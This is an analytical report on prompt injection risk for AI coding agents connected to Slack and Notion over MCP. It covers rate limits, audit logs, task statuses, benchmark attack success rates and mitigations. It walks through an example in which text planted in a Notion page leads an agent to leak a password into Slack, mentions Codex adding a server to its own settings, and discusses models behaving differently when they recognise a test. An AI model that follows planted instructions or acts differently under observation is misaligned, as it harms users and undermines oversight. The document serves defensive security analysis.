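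The July revision of MCP requires clients to include two headers in each HTTP request, which a gateway can read without opening the body. `Mcp-Method` gives the type of request, such as `tools/call`, and `Mcp-Name` gives the name of the tool. Model Context Protocol mentions rate limiters among the programs that can use these headers. For example, a company could let each agent read 30 Slack channels a minute but post only twice a minute.

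The headers name the tool but not what the agent asks it to do, so a search for "export feature" looks the same as a search for passwords. Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* notes that they also don't identify the caller or show whether the call should be allowed. To count calls per user, the gateway has to get the user's identity from another source, such as the access token.

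Shell commands and local servers that use standard input and output don't send these headers. Older clients don't either, and Notion still accepts their requests, so a gateway has to refuse those requests or read their bodies as before.

### Limits in the client

A model may retry a failed call, and it can do so much faster than a person. PolicyLayer's *notion-search* warns that an agent stuck in a retry loop could make thousands of calls a minute. PolicyLayer has an interest in giving this warning because it offers a proxy that restricts agents' calls, but the danger is plausible.

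Notion's *Request limits* advises developers to queue requests, wait as long as the service specifies, lengthen the wait after each refusal, and give up after a fixed number of attempts. If several parts of a program retry independently, they may all do so at the same moment and overload the service again. Notion now repeats the waiting time in the body of its error messages because some programs, including MCP clients, can't read it in the headers.

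PolicyLayer says read operations are generally safe to allow without restrictions because they change nothing, but adds that uncontrolled reading can leak sensitive information. For an agent that can also send data out, the risk of a leak matters more. Reading brings in the private data and the planted text, so a limit that covers only posting and editing leaves two parts of the lethal trifecta unrestricted.

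### Slack's stricter limits for apps outside its Marketplace

On 29 May 2025, Slack lowered its limits on the two API methods that read channel history and thread replies, but only for apps that other companies distribute commercially outside Slack's Marketplace. According to Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025), new apps of this kind and new installations of older ones can make one request a minute and receive at most 15 messages per request. Marketplace apps kept their old limits. Companies' own internal apps can still make 50 or more requests a minute and receive up to 1,000 messages per request.

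Slack says it introduced the new limits because unvetted apps could use these methods to exfiltrate large amounts of sensitive conversation. It reviews the security of Marketplace apps before listing them but does not certify them. Kemple, writing for Slack in *Data & security best practices for agentic Slack apps*, gives the same reason and says that customers' internal apps have "no restrictions" on accessing their data. However, those apps are exempt only from the new limits, and the ordinary ones still apply.

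Slack changed its terms of service at the same time. Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025) explains that apps such as Glean, a workplace AI product, could no longer keep long-term copies or indexes of the Slack data they obtained. McLaughlin and Palazzolo's *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data* reported that the restriction applied even if the customer had agreed to let the app keep the data. Glean told its customers that the change was hampering their ability to use their own data, according to CX Today's *Salesforce blocks competitors from using Slack data*.

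The rate limits also disrupted smaller products. Dust, which makes AI agents for companies, stopped importing Slack data for new customers while it worked to get an app into the Marketplace. *About Slack's new rate limits*, from the developer newsletter APIs You Won't Hate, suggested that Slack wanted to stop customers from using their own conversations with language models. It also said the limits covered internal apps, but Slack's *Clarifying rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) exempted those created before 29 May, and Slack's current policy exempts all of them.

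Slack first intended to lower the limits for existing installations in September 2025, then postponed the change to March 2026, and has since dropped it.

The new rate limits fit Slack's stated reason fairly well. They restrict the two methods that return conversations in bulk, and a company can avoid them by passing a free review. The rule against long-term copies is harder to explain as a defence against unvetted apps because it also covers Marketplace apps, which have passed that review. Slack argues that a copy stored outside Slack may let people read messages from private channels they don't belong to. That is a real risk, but the rule also makes it harder for other companies to compete with Slack's owner, Salesforce, in AI search.

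Slack's lower rate limits don't slow down a coding agent connected through Slack's MCP server, because the agent has to use a Marketplace or internal app, which always has the higher limits.

### Copying a workspace and copying a password

Suppose a developer's account can read 10 million Slack messages. At 50 requests a minute and 1,000 messages per request, an internal app can read 50,000 messages a minute, so it would need 200 minutes to copy them all.

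| | Internal app | New app outside the Marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 50 | 1 |
| Messages per request | 1,000 | 15 |
| Messages per minute | 50,000 | 15 |
| Time to copy 10 million messages | 3 hours 20 minutes | About 463 days |
| Calls needed to read one message with a password | 1 | 1 |

These times are rough estimates. Slack allows bursts above 50 requests a minute, which would make the copy faster. Small channels would make it slower because they don't fill a page of 1,000 messages, and threads would too because an app needs extra calls to read the replies.

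The page size of 1,000 comes from the API method, and Slack's overview of its MCP server doesn't list a page size for the tool that reads channels. If that tool returned 100 messages at a time, the same copy would take more than 33 hours. A coding agent would also have to load every page it reads through MCP into the model's context. At an assumed 30 tokens per message, processing 10 million messages would mean processing 300 million tokens, which would be slow and expensive. Bulk copying is therefore a more realistic danger from a hostile app, or from a thief calling the API directly with a stolen token, than from an injected agent.

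An injected agent can do serious harm with far less data. A password fits in one message, so the agent needs only one call to read it and another to send it out. Even Slack's strictest limit allows the read call in the first minute. If the password is in the repository, as in the developer's setup, the agent doesn't need to read Slack.

The published demonstrations also needed few calls. In PromptArmor's test of Notion's AI, a single edit leaked the contents of a hiring tracker. In the GitHub attack, the agent only had to read some data and open one pull request. Even a limit of a few calls a minute would not have stopped either attack.

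### Loops, monitoring and repeated attempts

Rate limits are most useful when harm grows with the number of calls. They stop a runaway agent from overloading a service or editing thousands of pages before anyone notices. They also give a company time to react to bulk copying. In the example above, somebody who noticed the copying after 20 minutes and revoked the token would prevent nine tenths of the messages from being copied. That requires either an automatic alarm or someone watching the logs, and an app that stays below the limit causes no rate-limit errors to set off an alarm.

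Rate limits can also reduce repeated injection attempts. For example, a service could restrict how many bug reports a stranger can submit in an hour. But many developers' agents may read the same planted report, or one agent may read it several times. Each reading is another injection attempt that a limit on submissions doesn't prevent.

A stricter limit also interrupts more legitimate work. On 26 September 2025, a fault at Slack applied rate limits to customers' internal apps. Slack's *Trouble with custom apps* (2025) reports that affected apps got errors when they tried to read conversations and the problem lasted about three and a quarter hours.

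Even a very low rate limit does not check whether a particular call is legitimate. If a company allowed its agent only one Slack search and one message per task, the agent would be much less useful, but a prompt injection could still make it use the search to find a password and the message to send that password to an outsider.

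## What status tracking and audit logs can and cannot show

A rate limit restricts legitimate calls and leaks alike, so a company may hope to recognise a leak in the three relevant kinds of record that the agent and its services keep.

| Record | Who writes it | What it contains | What a developer can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection status | The host | Whether a server is connected, needs authorization or has failed | Whether the agent can probably use the server now |
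| State of a call or task | The MCP server, which reports it to the client | Whether the work is running, waiting, finished or failed | How far the server has got with a request |
| Audit log | The service, or a gateway or host that the company runs | Who did what, to which item, and when | What happened earlier, as far as the log covers it |

### Connection status

Hosts choose their own labels, but "connected" generally means that the server has responded and, if it requires a token, has accepted the developer's token. "Needs authorization" means that the server requires a valid token and hasn't received one. "Failed" means that the host couldn't start or reach the server.

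In earlier versions of MCP, the client and server began with a handshake, and either could later send a `ping` to check that the other was still responding. The July 2026 revision removed both, according to the MCP project's changelog. Servers must now answer a `server/discover` request with their identity, capabilities and supported versions, but clients don't have to send one. A "connected" status therefore describes the latest exchange, and the next request may still fail, for example because an administrator has revoked the token.

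A connected server may still be hostile. The postmark-mcp email server worked, but it also copied users' emails to its developer. The list of connections is more useful for spotting a server that nobody remembers adding, such as the one Codex added to its own settings in Forever Security's test.

### Calls and long tasks

Under the July revision, the server marks the result of an ordinary tool call `complete`, or `input_required` if it needs something more, such as the user's confirmation. It uses a separate flag, `isError`, for results that report an error.

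A call that gets no response may still have sent data outside the company. For example, the network could fail after Slack posts a message but before the client receives the result. The client can no longer resume the broken response, so it has to send the request again as a new one. The NSA points out that MCP itself does not ensure that a repeated request has no further effect, so the message may appear twice.

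Model Context Protocol has a Tasks extension for jobs that take too long for a single response. It currently applies only to tool calls. The client states in its request that it supports tasks, and the server decides whether to create one. If it does, it returns a task ID, which the client uses to check on the work by sending `tasks/get` requests at intervals until the task ends. Servers can also send status updates to clients that subscribe to them.

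| Task status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `working` | The server is processing the request |
| `input_required` | The server is waiting for an answer, which the client sends with `tasks/update` |
| `completed` | The tool returned a result, which may report an error |
| `failed` | A protocol error ended the request |
| `cancelled` | A cancellation took effect before the work finished |

A task can have the status `completed` without having succeeded. If an export tool runs normally but reports that the developer lacks permission to open a page, the task still ends as `completed`, with the error in its result. A monitoring program that counts only `failed` tasks would miss these refusals, even though a series of them could be a sign that an injected agent is trying to reach private data.

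Cancelling a suspicious task may not stop it. The server has to acknowledge the request, but it can stop the task later or not at all, and the task may still end as `completed`. The client may delete its own record of the task as soon as it sends the request, so the developer may never learn how the task ended.

Servers can also delete old tasks. The July redesign removed the request that listed tasks, because many servers could not tell which tasks belonged to which caller and a list might have exposed other people's. An investigator therefore can't use MCP to list everything an agent started on a server, and needs the task IDs that the client kept.

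### Why a leak counts as completed

Suppose the developer asks for the export feature, and a guest has planted an instruction in the Notion page that describes the feature. The agent fetches the page, reads the database password from the repository and posts it in a Slack channel that the company shares with a customer.

The statuses in the attack are the same as in the harmless version of this request, in which the agent also fetches the page, reads files and posts in Slack. Notion's server returns the page and marks the result `complete`, the shell reads the file without an error, and Slack's server posts the message and marks that result `complete` too. If Slack's server had handled the post as a task, the task would have ended as `completed`.

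Each status is accurate, because each program carried out the call it received. Slack's server has no way to detect that the instruction to post the password came from a guest's paragraph in Notion. A failed leak might attract more attention than a successful one, because the developer might see an unexpected error if the agent's token didn't allow posting.

### Handles instead of sessions

Before July, an MCP server could assign a client a session ID and store information under it. The client then attached the ID to its later requests. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, explains that applications never shared a definition of a session. ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one from launch until the user closed the program. An automated survey of 1,000 open-source servers found that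 90% did not use session IDs in their own code and 2.5% stored application data under them.

Servers now keep information needed between calls under handles, which the model passes back in later calls. Notion's server already worked this way with pages. The tool that creates a page returns its ID, and the tool that edits pages takes that ID as input. The Model Context Protocol describes this as better than hidden session data because the model can see the handle and pass it from one tool to another.

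Visible handles also end up in more places. Alexander lists chat logs, text that users copy, and the prompts of subagents, which are agents that do part of a task for the main one. The client also has to put the task ID in the `Mcp-Name` header when it polls, so a gateway that logs headers will store task IDs.

This exposure adds to the danger Kale described from stolen handles. According to SecurityWeek, the internet security company Akamai warns that predictable identifiers could let an outsider take over a running workflow, access another agent's data or act across customer boundaries.

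Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* says that servers must not treat possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends random handles that expire and are stored under the user ID from the verified token. The tasks extension requires a permission check on every task request. A server without a login can't tie a handle to a user. Alexander recommends that such servers use handles with at least 128 bits of secure randomness and a limited lifetime, but anyone who obtains a handle still has access until it expires.

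Alexander argues that handles are more exposed than session IDs but don't create a new kind of weakness, since at least one official SDK already accepted a session ID without checking who was using it. Descope, which sells identity software, similarly notes that servers were already supposed to tie session data to the verified user under the old guidance, and that the new rule is almost the same. That is reassuring for operators who followed the old guidance, but a server that doesn't tie data to the verified user now relies on an identifier that more people and programs can see.

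Tying handles to users doesn't stop an injected agent, which presents the developer's own handle and OAuth token.

Servers that grouped log entries by session ID now need another key, such as the user's identity. The revision also documents a standard way to attach trace identifiers to requests, so investigators can match entries across different programs' logs. In the example, a shared trace could connect the Slack post to the developer's request for the export feature, but it would not identify the sentence in the Notion page that led the agent to post the password.

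### Cached tool lists

Tool lists could previously differ between sessions, so a client had to fetch them again for each session, and often for each subagent. The lists no longer depend on the connection, so a client can store one and share it with subagents. Each list now has a `ttlMs` value, which sets how many milliseconds the client may treat it as fresh, and a `cacheScope` value, which determines whether a shared gateway may store it too.

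If a server sets a 24-hour lifetime for its tool list and changes a tool description one hour after the client fetches it, the client may not detect the change for another 23 hours. The client can fetch the list sooner, but it receives change notices only if it subscribes to them.

The delay can protect the user for a while, because the model keeps reading the approved description after a hostile server has changed it. It harms the user if the stored description is poisoned and the provider has already corrected it. The server sets the lifetime and sends the notices, so a client can't rely on either to detect a hostile change. The NSA reports that users often don't learn of changes to a server they have already approved.

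### What audit logs contain

Slack says its audit logs record the use of outside AI tools whenever MCP tools interact with Slack data or take actions in Slack. Companies on its Enterprise plans can retrieve the logs through an API. Salesforce describes more than 150 types of event, covering channels, users, apps, files and workflows, but says the API can't monitor the content of messages or files. Administrators can filter events by the action, the user who took it, the item affected and the time, according to Slack's *Audit Logs API methods & actions*.

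A log entry for the agent's post could therefore show the channel and the time, but somebody would have to open the message to find the password. The entry would also list the developer as the user, because the agent uses the developer's token. Slack's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* says investigators can find out who asked AI systems for what. That information can mislead them after a prompt injection, since the developer asked only for an export feature.

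Slack also describes safeguards for its own AI, including Slackbot when it uses MCP. These safeguards include measures against prompt injection, phishing link filters, answer format checks, and blocks on high-risk queries. They may stop some attacks on Slackbot, but a company shouldn't assume they screen the messages Slack's server returns to Claude Code or Codex.

The NSA found that many MCP implementations log nothing or only minimal operational details, because the specification leaves audit requirements to whoever builds the server. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) likewise treats insufficient logging and monitoring as a separate threat category. MCP servers can send log messages to the client, but the July revision deprecated this feature and allows such messages only when the client requests them. These messages were never a substitute for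 an independent log, because a hostile server can omit anything from them.

The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact inputs, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. If Notion still has a suspect version of a page, an investigator can use the hash to check whether the agent received that version. In the example, the exact inputs include the database password, so the log would need protection as well.

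### What logs allow afterwards

To reconstruct the leak, an investigator would need Notion's record of the fetch, the host's record of the shell command and Slack's record of the post. Without the host's record, the investigator might find the password in Slack but not learn how the agent had obtained it.

Logs can also trigger alarms during an attack. Slack marks some unusual activity as anomaly events and lets administrators sign a member out manually or set up an automatic response. A sign-out may not disconnect the agent, so an administrator should also revoke its token. A company can also write its own rules, such as one that flags any agent that reads private material and then posts in a shared channel. Ordinary work will often match such a rule. If 200 developers' agents each matched it five times a day, the company would get 1,000 alarms a day, nearly all of them false.

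Even a perfect detection rule would trigger too late to stop a leak that needs only one outgoing call. The log entry appears when the call happens or afterwards, and a monitoring program that collects entries every five minutes may add up to five minutes of delay. The customer can read the message as soon as Slack posts it. An alarm helps much more against bulk copying, which takes longer.

If an agent leaks data in a single call, revoking the token afterwards prevents further calls but doesn't recover the data. The company can still make a leaked database password useless by changing it before anyone uses it. It can't do the same for a client list or an employee's salary. Deleting the message helps only if nobody outside the company has read or copied it.

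## How often injection succeeds in current tests

AI companies now publish figures on how often their models follow planted instructions, mostly in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In the best recent results, fewer than one attack in a hundred succeeds. But the same model can resist nearly every attack in one test and fail against about 30% in another, so a figure means little without a description of the test.

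### What a test measures

In a typical test, researchers give an agent an ordinary task, such as summarising an email or fixing a bug, and plant an instruction in something the agent will read during the task. They check whether the agent carried out the instruction. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that worked.

The success rate depends on the task, the agent's tools, where the researchers plant the text and how they define success. Some tests ensure that the agent sees the planted text, whereas a real agent might never open the page that contains it. Under a strict definition, an attack succeeds only if the private file reaches the attacker, while a looser definition may count any attempt to send it.

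Measured success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts, because the attacker needs only one success. They also depend heavily on whether the attacks are fixed or adaptive. A fixed test runs the same set of attacks against every model. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises the attack in response to the defence.

Researchers can also count successes by attempt or by scenario. Anthropic reports both in its system card for Claude Opus 5. In one test, the model operated a computer through the graphical interface, and an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 of 2,800. All the successes were in one scenario, where the rate was therefore about 7.5%. A user whose work resembled that scenario would face a much higher risk than the overall rate.

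### AgentDojo and the limits of fixed attacks

AgentDojo, published by Debenedetti, Zhang, Balunović and colleagues in 2024, became a standard early test. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. In the Slack workspace, the agent has 11 tools for actions such as reading channels, sending messages and fetching web pages. The 105 Slack test cases pair each of 21 ordinary tasks with each of five attacker goals. A program checks whether the attack worked by inspecting the simulated workspace, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

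The success rate depends heavily on the attack, as the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) showed in January 2025 when it used AgentDojo to test an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack already known succeeded in 11% of cases. The institute and its British counterpart then developed new attacks, the strongest of which succeeded in 81% of cases against the same model. The earlier rate was low mostly because the old attacks were weak.

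Developers can also train their models against public attacks. Anthropic reports that its models have saturated most public benchmarks, scoring too close to perfect for the results to distinguish one model from the next. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) gives the same reason for building GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack its other models.

A model that resists every injection attempt in one test may still fail against stronger attacks. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment without added safeguards. In Anthropic's later coding tests, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8. A stronger attacker is a more likely explanation than a weaker model.

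### Gray Swan's benchmark

The figures below are for slightly older models, mainly Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and may not hold for the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November.

Newer models are not always more robust. OpenAI reported regressions in its new models' resistance to jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get help that a model should refuse (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Jailbreaks differ from indirect prompt injection, but these regressions are a reason not to assume that the latest release resists injection better than the one before it.

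The most useful comparison of different companies' models is an indirect prompt injection benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK and US government AI institutes, Anthropic and other developers. Participants in a competition looked for attacks against leading models in 28 scenarios that covered coding, other tool use and computer use. The attacker's goals included stealing private data, destroying data and making unintended payments. After removing duplicates, the organisers selected 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models.

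Anthropic reports these results for an attacker with 15 attempts:

| Model | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, 0.5% against Opus 4.8 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The single-attempt rate for Sol was higher than the rate for 15 attempts against Opus 5.

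Anthropic published this comparison, and its own models came out ahead. However, it tested them without added safeguards, while the other companies' models ran on their public services, which may have included safeguards that would have improved their results. Anthropic notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is not directly comparable, because participants had developed their attacks against that model. Attacks tend to work better on the models they were written for, which may give a newer model an advantage.

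OpenAI later used a larger set of 1,810 attacks, which added material from a second round. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate was 20.0% on the smaller set used in Anthropic's comparison, so the larger set was probably harder. Astra's 8.5% therefore isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%. If Astra's rate fell in the same proportion as Sol's on the smaller set, it would be about 6%, but the two models might not respond alike to the change.

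### Adaptive attacks on coding agents

Anthropic tests coding separately with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. For each model and setting, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, or 8,000 in total. The table gives Anthropic's results for models using extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it acts. Probes, an added safeguard, check tool outputs for planted instructions.

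| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |

The row for Mythos 5 also applies to Claude Fable 5, because the two are the same model with different safeguards against misuse. With probes on, 0.41% of attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, about five times as many. Without probes, the rates were 0.45% and 7.03%, a nearly 16-fold difference. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the model itself, and the gap is smaller with probes on because they helped Opus 4.8 more.

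The differences among the top three models are too small to mean much. For Mythos 5, the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded rose from 8 to 11 when Anthropic turned the probes on. An extra check on incoming text should not make attacks easier, so the rise is probably due to chance. The gap between these models and Opus 4.8 is too large to be due to chance.

Extended thinking also made a large difference to Opus 4.8. Without it, 17.44% of injection attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Opus 5's rate without extended thinking was 0.41%, about the same as with it.

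A model's resistance to attacks in code and documentation is a poor guide to its resistance elsewhere, such as when a developer's agent opens Notion pages or issue trackers in a browser. Anthropic also ran attacks by professional testers in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5, which had done well in coding. The figure was 3.70% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5.

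### OpenAI's own tests

In its internal tests, OpenAI uses attacks generated with GPT-Red and reports the share that each model resisted. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, so 0.21% succeeded. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.77%.

GPT-6 Sol, from the same generation as Astra, did much worse. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) takes its figure from an OpenAI update of 7 October. That score means 2.87% of injections succeeded, nearly 14 times Astra's rate. A company that lets developers switch models within a coding agent should therefore check the figure for each model.

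How the three GPT-5.6 models rank in resistance to injection depends on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's indirect injection tests, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. On Gray Swan's benchmark the order was reversed, and attackers succeeded against Luna more than twice as often as against Sol.

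| Model | OpenAI's indirect tests, average per attack | Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The columns measure different things, so only the order of the numbers can be compared, not their size. The order may reverse because OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red and then tests them with GPT-Red's attacks. A model that has learned to resist one attacker's style may be less prepared for attacks that people invent in a competition. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half of the fixed prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, but it describes no such precaution for its injection tests.

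### What repeated attempts add

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, *p* is 0.2% and *n* is 15, which gives 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%. The measured rate is 2.0%.

Rounding explains part of the gap. A published 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which would give a combined figure between 2.2% and 3.7% if attempts were independent. The measured 2.0% is slightly below that range, which suggests that the chance of success varies between scenarios. Further attempts add little in scenarios where the model resists almost everything, so the combined figure rises more slowly than the formula predicts. However, the Opus 5 numbers are so small that they are only weak evidence of this variation.

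Older models with higher success rates show the pattern more clearly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
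|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

A simple model reproduces all three figures for Opus 4.5. Suppose that the attacks never work in 37% of the scenarios and that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of working in the rest. Averaged over all scenarios, an attacker then succeeds 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 34% with ten and 63% with 100. Real scenarios surely vary more than this, but the example shows that an average can combine scenarios where persistence gains an attacker nothing with others where at least one of 100 attempts almost always succeeds.

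Successful attacks on Opus 5 in the coding tests were also concentrated in certain scenarios. If all 8,000 attempts had had the same 0.56% chance of success, about 27 of the 40 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 13 did. Knowing which of its tasks are vulnerable is therefore more useful to a company than knowing the average success rate, but the published figures don't identify those tasks.

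Attempts also add up when many agents read the same text. If 1,000 agents read a planted bug report and each has a 0.2% chance of following its instructions, two will do so on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. A very low success rate can therefore be enough for an attacker who doesn't care which company is affected.

### Whether the cards understate the risk

TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages describe attacks in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. The real probability could be higher or lower than the published rates.

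Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real conditions because the attacker can practise on the exact scenarios and gets 200 attempts in each. Real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts raise their risk of being noticed. Anthropic chose this approach because a fixed set of known attacks can give false confidence, as the 2025 government test had shown.

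The argument about secrecy is weaker for common products. An attacker can buy access to Claude Code or Codex, connect it to Slack's and Notion's official servers, and test injections privately until one works. The attacker will know the tools and probably the model, though not the target's channels or permissions. The argument about detection depends on what the company monitors. A Slack message that an agent reads and ignores causes no error, so a failed attempt can look like ordinary conversation unless a probe or a colleague notices it.

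The coding test is also less adaptive than it sounds, because Shade developed its attacks against earlier models and then used them on Opus 5 in the same scenarios. An attacker trained against Opus 5 might have done better. The live bug bounty, in which people attack the new model directly, could have helped settle this, but Anthropic was still setting it up when it published the card.

Some critics worry that models behave better when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found signs of such recognition affecting a choice in 43% of the transcripts from its behaviour audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, but says Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far this changed the model's behaviour. OpenAI also reports more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

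This criticism concerns general audits of behaviour, and its implications for injection tests are less clear. A model that becomes suspicious because a tool output contains a strange instruction is doing what its developer wants, even if it wrongly concludes that the instruction is part of a test, because the same suspicion would protect a real user. The result would be misleading if the model recognised that the workspace was artificial, for example from invented company names, and was less careful in a real workspace. It isn't possible to tell these cases apart from the published attack success rates.

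The figures may also overstate the risk from an ordinary attacker. Gray Swan's benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked well across several models, and most people who plant text in a Slack channel would be less skilled than the competition's participants. For its browser test, Anthropic selected environments in which the model always saw the attack, but in practice the agent may never fetch the planted message.

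### How closely the tests match an agent connected to Slack and Notion

The cards for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra report injection results for coding, tool use, computer use and browsing, but no separate rate for Slack or Notion. OpenAI used to report a test called "Connectors", a name it also used for links between ChatGPT and outside services. It dropped the test because recent models had saturated it. That suggests these models resist the old attacks, but it also removed the result that, judging by its name, was closest to the developer's setup. LivePI, a test from May 2026, is closer to that setup than most because it includes text planted in group chats and repositories.

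Two of OpenAI's newer tests resemble the setup in some respects. In one, the agent had a browsing task and could find a simulated message board containing instructions to behave improperly, for example by disclosing private information. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never carried out the improper actions that the test looked for. The board is much like a Slack channel, but its messages appeared to come from other AI agents, and a model may treat such messages differently from a colleague's request.

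The other test used realistic workplace applications for messaging, email and project management. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, using ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, so the results don't describe ordinary work. GPT-6 Astra caused data exfiltration in 4.3% of the relevant cases, against 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI gave the models its policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, Sol's rate fell to 8.8%, but Astra's stayed about the same, at 4.5%. These results suggest that injection figures alone don't capture the risk of leaks, since an agent can also share the wrong file because it misunderstood the request.

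The protocol itself may also affect the results. *Breaking the Protocol* (January 2026) reports that MCP raised attack success rates by 23–41% compared with equivalent integrations without it. If that is a relative increase, it would raise a rate of 2.0% to 2.5–2.8%, a smaller difference than the one between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. The paper predates the July revision of MCP, so its figures may not apply to current servers. The host also matters, because Huang and colleagues got different results from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Desktop and Claude Code.

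The success rates in the system cards are far lower than the 85% that Tenet Security reported for Sentry error reports and the more than 90% that Forever Security reported for Codex. Neither company gave the number of attempts. Different models may explain some of the gap, but in both attacks the planted text also looked like something the agent was supposed to act on, such as a recommended fix.

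Many benchmark attacks try to make the agent do something plainly unrelated to the user's task, such as sending a private file to a stranger. A model can learn to refuse those instructions and still follow a harmful one that looks like a plausible repair step. A model that resists 99% of the attacks in a benchmark may still implement a harmful requirement that a guest adds to a Notion specification, if the requirement fits the rest of the specification.

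## Measures that limit the damage when the model is fooled

No model resists every planted instruction, so a company also needs measures that still work when the model follows one. These measures can apply to the text the agent reads, how its actions are approved, the computer it runs on, the network addresses it can reach, or which abilities a single agent combines.

### Filters on tool outputs

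A filter checks what a tool returns before the model reads it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that tool calls in Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, pass through proxies that can run this check. The check adds some delay, but a small, fast model can do it. Anthropic prefers it to searching logs later, because a successful leak appears in the log only as an authorized call.

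When the check in Claude Code finds a likely injection, it adds a warning to the model's context. The model can still use the rest of a page that contains one malicious sentence, but the warning only helps if the model follows it. Deleting the suspicious text would protect better against attacks, but a false alarm could then remove part of a specification.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that defences of this kind generally depend on learned behaviour and offer no hard guarantee. A filter for Notion pages has the same difficulty as the agent's own model, because a guest's harmful requirement may look like the legitimate ones. Simpler filters, such as length limits and lists of forbidden words, behave predictably, but an attacker can choose different words.

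Filters that go by author, such as GitHub's lockdown mode, avoid judging the wording, but they depend on reliable information about authorship.

### Confirmation and the habit of approving

When Claude Code launched, the agent could read files freely but had to ask the user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

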